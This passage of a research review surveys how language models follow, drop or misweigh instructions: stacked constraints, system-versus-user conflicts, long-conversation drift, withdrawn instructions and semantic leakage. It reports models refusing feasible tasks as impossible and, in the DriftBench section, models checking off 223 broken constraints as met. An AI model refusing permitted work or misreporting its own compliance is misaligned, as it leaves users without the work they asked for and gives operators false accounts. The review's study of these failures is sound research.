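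Joint success fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight. It dropped below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Many of these constraints are much odder than anything in a customer-service prompt. Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the conversations in AdvancedIF, an expert-written set with up to 20 criteria per conversation, though a judge model did the scoring.

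#### Accumulation or conflict

Vasileva tested whether constraints interfere with one another by measuring the correlation between failures in 601 pairs of constraints. A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the two constraints always fail together. The average was 0.067. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic on a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a reply with six sentences breaks both the acrostic and a five-sentence limit.

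Vasileva concludes that failures mostly just add up, so choosing constraints that go well together helps little. This holds only for lists without contradictions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, stacked up to 20 of 24 instructions, and compliance fell from about 96% to as low as 20%. They attribute the fall to conflicts between pairs of instructions. For example, "output JSON" is incompatible with nine others on their list. Having a model rewrite the stacked prompt before use recovered up to 11 percentage points for weaker models but made almost no difference for stronger ones.

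#### Why 41% and 5.7% do not fit the formula

If each of the eight constraints held independently with probability 0.41, all eight would hold only 0.08% of the time. The measured rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher. This gap is weaker evidence against independence than it appears, because 0.41 and 5.7% are both averages over very different models.

Suppose one model satisfies each of two constraints 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. They satisfy both constraints 81% and 1% of the time, an average of 41%. Squaring the average individual rate of 50% gives only 25%, because averaging first removes the difference between the models, and the better model produces nearly all the joint successes.

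In Vasileva's data, the individual rates at eight constraints ranged from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. If failures were independent, each model's chance of satisfying all eight would be its individual rate raised to the eighth power. Those chances average 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. So Vasileva's description of the result as a model that passes 41% of individual constraints and all eight 5.7% of the time is misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had an individual rate of 41.2%, and with independent failures it would have satisfied all eight about once in 1,200 replies.

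Differences in difficulty between constraints don't explain the rest of the gap. If a model independently satisfies one constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, it satisfies both 9% of the time, compared with 25% if it satisfied each half the time. Some lists happen to be easy throughout and others hard, which raises the average again. For lists drawn at random, the two effects roughly cancel. Pooling constraints could raise the joint rate only if easy ones tended to occur together, perhaps because they are more often compatible.

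More likely, some models fail many constraints in the same reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 30.2% of individual constraints when given eight at a time. It would almost never have satisfied all eight if those successes had been spread evenly over its replies, but it would have done so 30.2% of the time if they had all been in the same replies. That difference alone would add 2 percentage points to the average of the 15 models. Refusals and replies that reach the length limit can produce this pattern, and both were common for some models. The pattern has little effect on Vasileva's average correlation because, for each pair of constraints, it uses the median across models.

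#### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. One of them, asking the model to plan before answering, made no clear difference. With each added constraint, the compliance rate fell to 95.2% of its previous value with planning and to 94.8% in a control with the same token budget.

Having each model check and revise its own reply raised joint success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

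The third remedy was to generate five replies and count a success if any of them satisfied every constraint. If each reply succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$, at least one of five replies would succeed 67% of the time. The measured gains peaked at 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half of what this formula predicted. The five replies nearly always differed, but they tended to fail in the same way. An operator also needs a checker to pick out the successful reply.

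Self-correction and retries let models handle one or two more constraints before their rate of satisfying all constraints at once fell below half. A larger token budget helped DeepSeek V4 Pro as much, taking it from three constraints to five. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Some of the decline in Vasileva's main results therefore came from models running out of tokens, often because they wrote out their reasoning first.

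### Dozens and hundreds of rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included the same five kinds of rule: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or forbade a particular word. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, and each figure is based on 160 essays.

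| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav says the rate of perfect essays is zero by 80 rules for every model and format, but the table shows four perfect essays out of 800 at 80 rules, three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B. It shows none at 120 or 160 rules.

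The share of essays that followed every rule fell much faster than the growing number of rules alone would explain, even though the added rules were easier. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did in a list of ten, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of essays and all 80 in 60%.

Kutomanov argues that tests like this one can't separate the model's limits from the growing difficulty of the task. All the required words have to fit into the same short essay, so each new rule leaves fewer essays that satisfy all the rules, even if no two contradict each other.

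#### Format, placement and order

Eliav wrote the same rules as Markdown bullets, plain lines, prose and a table. For four of the five models, results with Markdown and plain text were similar, and neither was consistently better. Qwen 35B usually did better with plain text, by 4.8 percentage points at 160 rules. The clearest problem was with Gemini, which followed 18.1 percentage points fewer rules when 40 of them were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines. Many of the failed replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's own check of the rules, instead of an essay.

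With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 5, so an operator would have to test the effect on each model.

In short lists of up to 12 randomly ordered constraints, Vasileva found almost no correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model satisfied it. *Order Matters*, a 2025 study that Vasileva cites, found that reordering constraints could change performance by up to 25%, and that models did best with the hardest constraints first. Both results can be correct, because random ordering puts hard and easy constraints in each position equally often, which hides any advantage of sorting them by difficulty.

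The position effect is clearer in longer lists. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asks for a business report that includes 10 to 500 given words. According to Kutomanov, models broke instructions in the first and last thirds of short lists about equally often. When the list had 150 to 200 words, they missed noticeably more from the last third than from the first. At extreme lengths, the errors were spread evenly again.

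Even the best of the 20 models included only 68% of the required words when there were 500. Most errors were omissions when many words were required. Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

#### A measure of instruction capacity

In Kutomanov's own test, the model receives a stream of unrelated nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means it must replace every "lake" with "stone". The model doesn't have to fit every rule into one meaningful essay, and following one rule doesn't make any other harder to follow. A program computes the correct text, and each place where a rule applies counts as one trial.

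Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of word-replacement rules at which a model makes a given share of the replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini, 642,430 trials gave a capacity of about 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the capacity was 18 to 19.

Even if each rule applied only once and errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on each of 37 rules would produce an error-free text only 15% of the time.

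Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. It's also unclear how well a model's capacity for word replacement predicts how many ordinary instructions it can follow. Kutomanov hopes to use that capacity to calibrate a future meter for ordinary prompts.

### Which instructions models break most

Instructions to produce an exact count are among the hardest to follow. In Harada and colleagues' test, GPT-4o met a character-count requirement 62% of the time when it was the only instruction. It always complied when the only instruction was to add a title or to avoid commas.

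Pass rates for counts and other structural constraints also fall faster as constraints are added. In Vasileva's experiment, each added constraint reduced these pass rates, as a share of their original level, by twice as much as it reduced those for constraints on words. A required word can be included at a single point, while a ban on repeating any word applies throughout the text. Vasileva measured this difference by giving partial credit, so that a 48-word reply to a request for 50 words scored 0.96 although it failed the check. The ban on repetition had an average score of 78.6% but a pass rate of only 28.4%. For required words, the gap between the two was about 2 percentage points. Pass rates tended to fall faster for constraints with larger gaps as the list grew.

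Replies avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time, and the rate barely fell with longer lists. But a model may have had no reason to use the word anyway. Such an instruction could be what Zhu calls redundant, meaning that replies usually follow it but adding it has almost no effect.

Models are more likely to miss requirements for the end of a reply, such as a closing sentence, when they also have another task to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting instructions with other tasks in more than 8,000 prompts to three models. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall, and by up to 50% for requirements at the end. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Emphasising the instruction and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to 90–100%, though the experiment doesn't show which change helped. This approach became unreliable when several constraints applied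 at once.

MultiVerse, published in November 2026, shows what more recent models get wrong when they work as agents. It has 35 simulated services, such as email and payments, and nine categories of instruction about how to carry out a task. The twelve models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. On average, they most often violated instructions about:

- what to say in a response and how to format it;
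- when to ask the user for clarification and when to proceed;
- the process to follow, such as avoiding redundant tool calls.

The models had different weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra violated 1.1% of the criteria on clarification, and Gemini 3.8 Flash violated 1.8% of those on the order of actions. On process, even the most compliant model, GLM 5.2, violated 10.0%. Only about half of the tasks came with such instructions. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at those tasks, the agent achieved the required result but broke an instruction about how to do it, so a test of the result alone would have passed these attempts.

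These rates probably overstate how often agents break ordinary instructions, because the annotators added instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve and kept only the tasks it then failed. MultiVerse doesn't systematically vary the number of instructions, so it can't show whether compliance falls more slowly in the newest models as lists grow.

### Whether the model ignored the instruction

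A model can fail a check without ignoring the instruction. It can try and fail, refuse, or comply in a way the checker doesn't recognise. Vasileva took 5,267 cases where a model failed to avoid a given letter and sorted them by what had happened.

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model attempted the text but used the letter | 4,022 |
| The model refused, using the letter in its explanation | 989 |
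| The model used the letter while restating the rule | 210 |
| The checker confused capital and small letters | 46 |

Refusals were 19% of the total, but about 90% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The three Llama models never refused. The generator had removed lists that contradicted themselves, so most of these refusals were mistakes about what was possible. The instruction still influenced the reply in these cases, because it appears there as the reason for not writing the text.

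Across the 4,022 attempts, 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva takes this to mean that models either use the forbidden letter right away or avoid it throughout. But the letters were fairly common, so a model that ignored the rule would also have used them early.

Partial credit can't show whether the model ignored an instruction either. A text with 48 words instead of the required 50 scores 0.96, but ordinary prose can also score well on some constraints by chance. Zhu's comparison, which replaces the instruction with neutral text, is a better test. If the forbidden letter became much more frequent without the rule, the rule had an effect even in texts that broke it.

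Omissions are the failures most likely to show that a model ignored an instruction. When an IFScale prompt requires 500 specific words and the report leaves out 160, those 160 instructions had no visible effect, though the model might have considered some of the words in its reasoning and found no place for them. By contrast, some replies in Kutomanov's test lost the line structure of the text altogether. The checker marks the rest of the replacements in those replies as failures, although the model didn't drop any particular rule.

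Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with a provable contradiction, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. These failures don't show whether the model noticed the instruction it broke.

Checkers also wrongly pass some replies and wrongly fail others. In Vasileva's audit, 82.4% of the passes on a constraint about code blocks came from empty blocks. IFEval, the 2023 benchmark that established this kind of checking, sometimes failed replies that contained a required phrase because the model had highlighted it with markup. In MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues estimate that their checker wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before they corrected it.

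A strict checker can make a model look incapable of a task it can do. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested small, compressed models on multiple-choice questions and accepted only the bare label of the correct option. Phi-3 3.8B scored 64.4% when the options were numbered 1 to 4, but 0.03% when they were lettered A to D. It could answer many of the questions, so the near-zero score mostly reflects how it wrote its answers.

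## Instructions that are overruled, forgotten or outlive their withdrawal

A model can break an instruction even when the prompt contains few others. The instruction may compete with the user's request, with the model's usual way of doing a task, or with anything later in the conversation. Suppose the system prompt forbids the travel company's assistant to mention the merger, and a customer asks, "Has the merger changed your refund policy?" A natural answer would mention the merger.

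### System prompt against user message

The company's rule should prevail under OpenAI's ranking. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) measures how often it does, testing 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user message. Most of the requests are harmless in themselves. In one case, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples".

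On average, the models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, they succeeded 96.6% of the time, so most of the failures come from conflicts between the request and the rule. The rate depends on what the system prompt restricts.

| Subject of the rule | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Arguments of tool calls | 91.5% |
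| Language, wording and format | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% |

The figure for tools is low largely because models often broke blanket bans. They obeyed a ban on all tools 53.2% of the time, but a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time. Obedience also varied widely by model, with GPT 5.4 averaging 98.3% across the six kinds of rule and Qwen 3 235B averaging 60.4%.

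In 99 of the scenarios, firmer wording raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, by adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts at overriding the rule. Compliance was 85.0% with a stricter version that also prescribed a scripted refusal. This lower score doesn't show that models broke the rule more often, because a reply had to both obey the rule and give the scripted refusal to pass.

A refusal can count as a pass when the rule is a prohibition. If the assistant answers the merger question with "I can't help with that," it has followed the rule, but the customer has learned nothing about refunds.

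In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in six older models, including GPT-4o. Their prompts paired incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences in the system prompt and fewer than five in the user's message. The models met a requirement in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies when it was the only one, but met the system prompt's requirement in 9.6% to 45.8% when the user's message conflicted with it, depending on the model. Newer models are probably better, but the tests also differ. Geng and colleagues scored the requested text, whereas a refusal can be enough to pass the newer benchmark.

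Each pair of requirements appeared both ways round, with either one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. A model that always followed the same requirement, wherever it appeared, would have obeyed the system prompt in half of the replies that met either one. Qwen's 9.6% and Llama 8B's 10.1% are so far below half that both models probably followed the user's message more often, though it also came later in the prompt. Replies that met neither requirement also lower these rates.

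To measure a model's own preferences, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message, in both orders, and computed

$$\text{bias} = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{r_1 + r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of replies that met each requirement. A value of 0 means no preference, while 1 or −1 means that the model always chose the same requirement. If a system prompt happens to ask for what the model prefers, an operator may conclude that it has an authority it lacks. The replies seldom reveal the problem, since even the most forthcoming model mentioned the contradiction only 20.3% of the time.

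### Which step goes wrong

To obey the right instruction, a model must identify the instructions that apply, decide which has priority, and write a reply that follows that decision. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses the model's reasoning trace to identify the first of these steps that went wrong in each failure.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) applied this division to an unusual conflict, in which the system prompt and the user's message each tell the model to process the other. For example, the system prompt might say to put the user's message between XML tags, while the user's message says to swap capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct reply is the user's message, unchanged, between the tags. The researchers paired 99 such operations to make 9,544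 usable prompts and used a program to compute the exact correct reply to each. The six models in the main comparison gave that reply for 9.7% to 55.0% of the prompts.

The table shows where four models went wrong. The rows don't all add up to 100% because some requests failed altogether.

| Model | Misidentified the tasks | Chose the wrong task | Did the right task incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
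| Gemma4-12B | 53.9% | 6.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 12.4% | 80.8% |
| Kimi K3 Max | 4.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

Incorrect execution was the largest category for eight of the nine models in this analysis. But the analysis leaves out replies that exactly matched the user's instruction, which are the clearest cases of choosing the wrong task. Gemma4-12B failed on about 5,500 prompts and the analysis covers only 3,272, which implies that about 2,200 of its replies, or 40% of its failures, carried out the user's instruction perfectly. The gap is about 140 replies or fewer for each of the other four models for which both figures are available.

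The tasks are also hard. They include reversing a text character by character and shifting every letter one place in the alphabet, and a reply fails if even one character is wrong. Some models would presumably make such mistakes even without a conflict.

Training on these odd prompts still helped with ordinary conflicts. Chen and colleagues divided each model's performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on the same kind of task without one. Averaged over four benchmarks, fine-tuning raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than 2 points.

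Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for the conflict in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. By about the tenth layer, a simple classifier could predict well whether the reply would follow the system prompt, the user or neither. In 25.6% of the prompts, the two requirements had opposite effects on the score of the reply's first token, and the system prompt's requirement favoured that token in only 10.9% of those cases. In other prompts, the user's message contained both requirements and claimed that most professionals follow one of them. That requirement prevailed in 71.7% of the conflicts. The network represented the conflict, but the system role had less effect than a claim of popularity. The evidence covers only attention's direct effect on one token in a small model.

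### Instructions against habit

An instruction can fail even if nothing else in the prompt opposes it, because training has given the model a usual way of doing the task. An example would be an instruction to answer "yes" if a booking is *not* refundable. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, published in July 2026, tested three instructions of this kind: choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number. Its failure rate covers only questions that the model gets right under the ordinary instruction:

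$$P(\text{ordinary answer despite the unusual instruction} \mid \text{correct under the ordinary one})$$

The table gives this rate for Qwen3.5 models of five sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Size | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
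| 27 | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

When told to choose a wrong option, the smallest model still chose the right one almost every time. Larger models generally followed the instruction more often, but the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one on MultiArith. The arithmetic failure rates for the two smallest models are weak evidence because they cover only the problems each model solved, which were 9% and 6% of the 180.

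The wording of the instruction made a large difference to some of the middle-sized models. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on financial news averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have failed about 6% of the time or less with one wording and about 85% or more with another.

The models had to answer with reasoning switched off. Finding the correct answer and then changing it takes two steps, so small models may have failed in some cases because they couldn't do both without writing out the first step.

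### Instructions over a long conversation

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user asked everyday questions. The replies had to meet requirements taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or being snarky. A judge model checked whether each reply met every requirement then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first reply and the last.

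| Requirements | Average of 11 models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One from the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

The drops of more than 11% and more than 40% in the abstract are close to the best model's results and understate the average decline.

The 63% reflects added requirements as well as time, because those conversations start with one requirement and end with three. The 38% is a better measure of decay because the number of requirements stays the same.

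Some models may also no longer have had the requirement in their input, because the software dropped the earliest turns when a conversation exceeded the model's context window. This can't explain why accuracy still fell by 27% on average in a mixed test where every active requirement was at most 15 turns old.

When a new requirement replaced the old one, even late in the conversation, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. Models could therefore still follow a new instruction after dozens of turns.

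Coding agents show a milder decline within a single task. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with an instruction to start every function with a particular comment. Without the instruction, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never included the comment, so all of its adherence was due to the instruction.

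Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 90% of the time at first would comply 79% of the time after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven, with the first omission typically at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data.

A second file that forbade such comments had no detectable effect on compliance, and neither did the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, or the position of the instruction in it. There is statistical evidence that length and the contradictory file have no effect, but for position the tests only failed to detect one.

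### Breaking a rule that the model can restate

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) uses a benchmark called DriftBench to test whether adherence decays because the model forgets its instructions. The model receives a research brief with five to eight firm constraints and writes a proposal. Over the following turns, the user presses for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel." After each of the first five turns, the model restates the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so the restatement can't serve as a reminder.

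All seven models restated the constraints almost perfectly, yet many of their final proposals broke at least one. Kruthof calls the share of runs in which this happened the knows-but-violates rate. It ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

Most of the breaches were minor. A run counts even if the proposal only stretches one constraint, and Opus rated 91.1% of the counted runs no worse than that. Llama's rate was 93.4%, but it stretched or violated 15.2% of the individual constraints. Opus was a lenient rater, though. Human raters found a violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs they checked, compared with 7.7% when the user made a single request.

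Forgetting can't fully explain these breaches. The brief was still in the prompt, the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window, and the models could reproduce the constraints whenever asked. But being able to reproduce the constraints doesn't show how much weight they had while the model was writing the proposal, so several explanations remain possible.

One explanation for forgotten instructions is that the model can retrieve a rule when asked about it but doesn't do so unprompted. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. With one unrelated exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. When they asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly. In their tests of formatting rules, Gemma and Qwen omitted or misstated the system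 prompt's rule in their reasoning more often in longer conversations. Adding a separate step in which the model checks for conflicts or reviews its draft reduced violations of such rules by 81% to 99% across three models.

Kruthof had models restate the brief after the second and fourth turns of the conversation. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. The remaining violations suggest that failure to retrieve the rule is not the only problem.

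Another explanation is that the latest request outweighs the earlier constraints. Requests for improvement lowered adherence more than the same number of turns in which the user said only "Continue." For Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of proposals that broke a constraint was 42.1% before any request for improvement, 78.9% after the first and 86.8% by the fifth turn. A reaction to the new request explains this sudden rise better than gradual forgetting does.

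Kruthof argues against this explanation because the same requests produced very different rates in different models. This objection is weak because models may differ in how much weight they give the latest message. A stronger objection is that accuracy also fell in the 50-turn conversations, where the new questions did not pressure the model to abandon its requirements.

Models may also misjudge whether their own text complies. The final proposals in DriftBench included a checklist of constraints. The checklists from five of the models covered 229 constraints that those models had broken or stretched. The models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. Gemma could reliably tell that a reply was in the wrong language, but checking whether a research plan stays within its budget is harder.

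These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. Kariyappa and Suh found that the most common point of failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the conversation.

### Instructions that persist after withdrawal

A withdrawn instruction creates the opposite problem, because the model should stop following it even though its text is still in the prompt. For instance, a customer may ask the assistant to put the booking number in every reply and later say this is no longer necessary.

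Zhu tested whether models keep following withdrawn instructions, using conversations in which a user asks for a program with several extra, empty functions and, after some unrelated turns, withdraws the request for one of them. A program that still contains that function counts as a relapse. Qwen3-8B relapsed in 1.1% of runs when the user had requested two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 runs each, which suggests their true rates are below about 0.5%.

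The other functions were still required, so the model had to leave out one item from a list of nearly identical ones. With eight requests, a program that included every function would satisfy all seven that still applied. This may be why the rate rises so steeply with the number of requests.

The relapse rate was already 0.233 immediately after the withdrawal and was no higher several turns later. The model can't have copied the function from its own earlier programs, because the conversations contained only the user's messages. The original request must therefore still have had some influence. Some programs defined the function next to a comment that it had been removed.

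A one-sentence note that the request had been withdrawn reduced the relapse rate by about a third, from 0.135 to 0.087. An irrelevant note of similar length left it at 0.140, so the note's content seems to matter, although the effect is only borderline in a more cautious statistical test. A sentence that said what to do instead lowered the rate to 0.047.

The most effective remedy was to replace the conversation with a single list of the instructions still in force. Zhu found no relapses in 378 programs written this way. But 6.0% of the replies then contained code that the checker couldn't parse, compared with 0.2% for the original conversations.

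## Content that shapes the output without being acknowledged

When a model keeps following a withdrawn request, anyone who knows about the request can see its effect in the program the model writes. Other parts of a prompt affect only the theme of a text or the choice of an answer, and a reader may have no reason to suspect that they had any effect.

### Semantic leakage

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got back "school bus driver". They called this semantic leakage, in which a word irrelevant to the task pulls the output towards its meaning. For a man who likes koalas, the model chose eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. Even the literal meaning of an idiom can affect the output. When a prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, the output had her staying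 at home the next day with an injured ankle.

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues paired each of 109 prompts with a control that omitted the irrelevant concept, such as "His favorite food is". They then computed how similar the concept was to the output with it ($s_{\text{test}}$) and to the output without it ($s_{\text{control}}$):

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{control}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{control}})$$

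A model that never leaks should have a Leak-Rate of 50%. By one similarity measure, the 13 models scored between 66.8% and 78.1%. If leaking outputs are always closer to the concept and the rest split evenly, a Leak-Rate of 75% means that half of the outputs leaked, not 75% of them. Two annotators who didn't know the study's purpose also found leakage, though their rate for Llama 3 70B Instruct was 66.7%, lower than the automatic scores of 71.2% to 77.3%.

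The training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised the Leak-Rate in all five pairs of Llama models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues suspect this happens because the training favours specific answers over generic ones, and a leaked detail makes an answer more specific, but they did not test this explanation.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and found that details about the first man leaked into answers about the second in all nine models. Four models leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. This suggests that the school bus driver was not just a guess about what sort of person likes yellow. Stereotypes leaked too. When someone merely walked past a cosmetics store or had similar contact with something associated with women,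 the share of answers giving the person's likely gender as female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Emotional tone can leak as well, according to *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025).

### A secret word in a story

Those prompts didn't tell the model to ignore the yellow or the koalas. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether models can keep a word's meaning out of their writing when told to. A writer model receives one of five system prompts and writes a story of about 450 words.

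| Condition | What the system prompt tells the writer |
|---|---|
| No secret | It is a creative writer |
| Not suppressed | Its word is X |
| Don't reveal | Its secret word is X, which it must not mention or hint at |
| Actively hide | It must also avoid any theme, image or wording associated with X |
| Decoy | It must not mention X, and should focus on the word Y instead |

A guesser, normally the same model, then reads two stories written with different secret words and picks the one that belongs to a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 15 words give 105 pairs of stories. Holtzman and West presented each pair in both orders and asked about both words, for a total of 420 trials per model. Using both orders matters because some guessers favour a position. In trials with only one order, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time.

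No story contained its secret word. But when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an old stringed instrument and its bow, and when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table gives the share of correct choices. It also gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which a guesser with up to 20 attempts named the exact word in the "don't reveal" condition.

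| Model | Don't reveal | Actively hide | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The instruction not to reveal the word lowered guessers' accuracy for four of the five models in the main analysis. Without it, guessers identified the right story 97% to 100% of the time for those four. With it, accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, accuracy was 78% with or without the instruction.

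Other models can detect the theme too. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

The scores are less certain than 420 trials would suggest, because the design implies only one story per word, so each model was tested on the same 15 stories many times. GPT-5.4's 41.9% combines words it always got right, such as "entropy", with words it never got right, such as "bracket". It also scored below 50% with two other sets of 15 words, so its low score is probably not due to chance, but the effect is small. The four leading models also scored high with the other words, though they scored only 60% to 70% with ordinary nouns drawn at random.

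#### Why a score below 50% is informative

When the writer had to actively hide the word, GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 8.8% of the time. Always choosing the story it rejected would have been right 91.2% of the time. The stories must therefore have carried information about the word, because guessing without any would be right about half the time.

The score is so low because the writers overcorrect and write the opposite of what they have to hide. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at more than ninety miles an hour. That story contains less patience than almost any other would, so a guesser looking for patience picks the alternative.

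For two equally likely stories, a guess that is right with probability $a$ gives at least $1 - H(a)$ bits of mutual information about the correct choice, where $H(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. By this measure, GPT-5.4's avoidance (8.8% accuracy, 0.57 bits) revealed more about the correct choice than Llama's ordinary leakage (79.3% accuracy, 0.26 bits).

To use this information, a reader has to know that the writer was avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the guessers to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose above 50% for Opus and Grok but not for the other four models they tried. A reader also needs a candidate word. Across the seven models, guessers who had to name the secret unaided succeeded in 45 of 210 trials when the writer was told not to reveal it, but in 2 of 210 when the writer was told to actively hide it.

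#### What makes a secret leak

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. The Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size, but the Gemma models all come from one release. Holtzman and West think larger models attend better to the system prompt and write more varied texts, so a slight influence from the secret can decide between equally good ideas.

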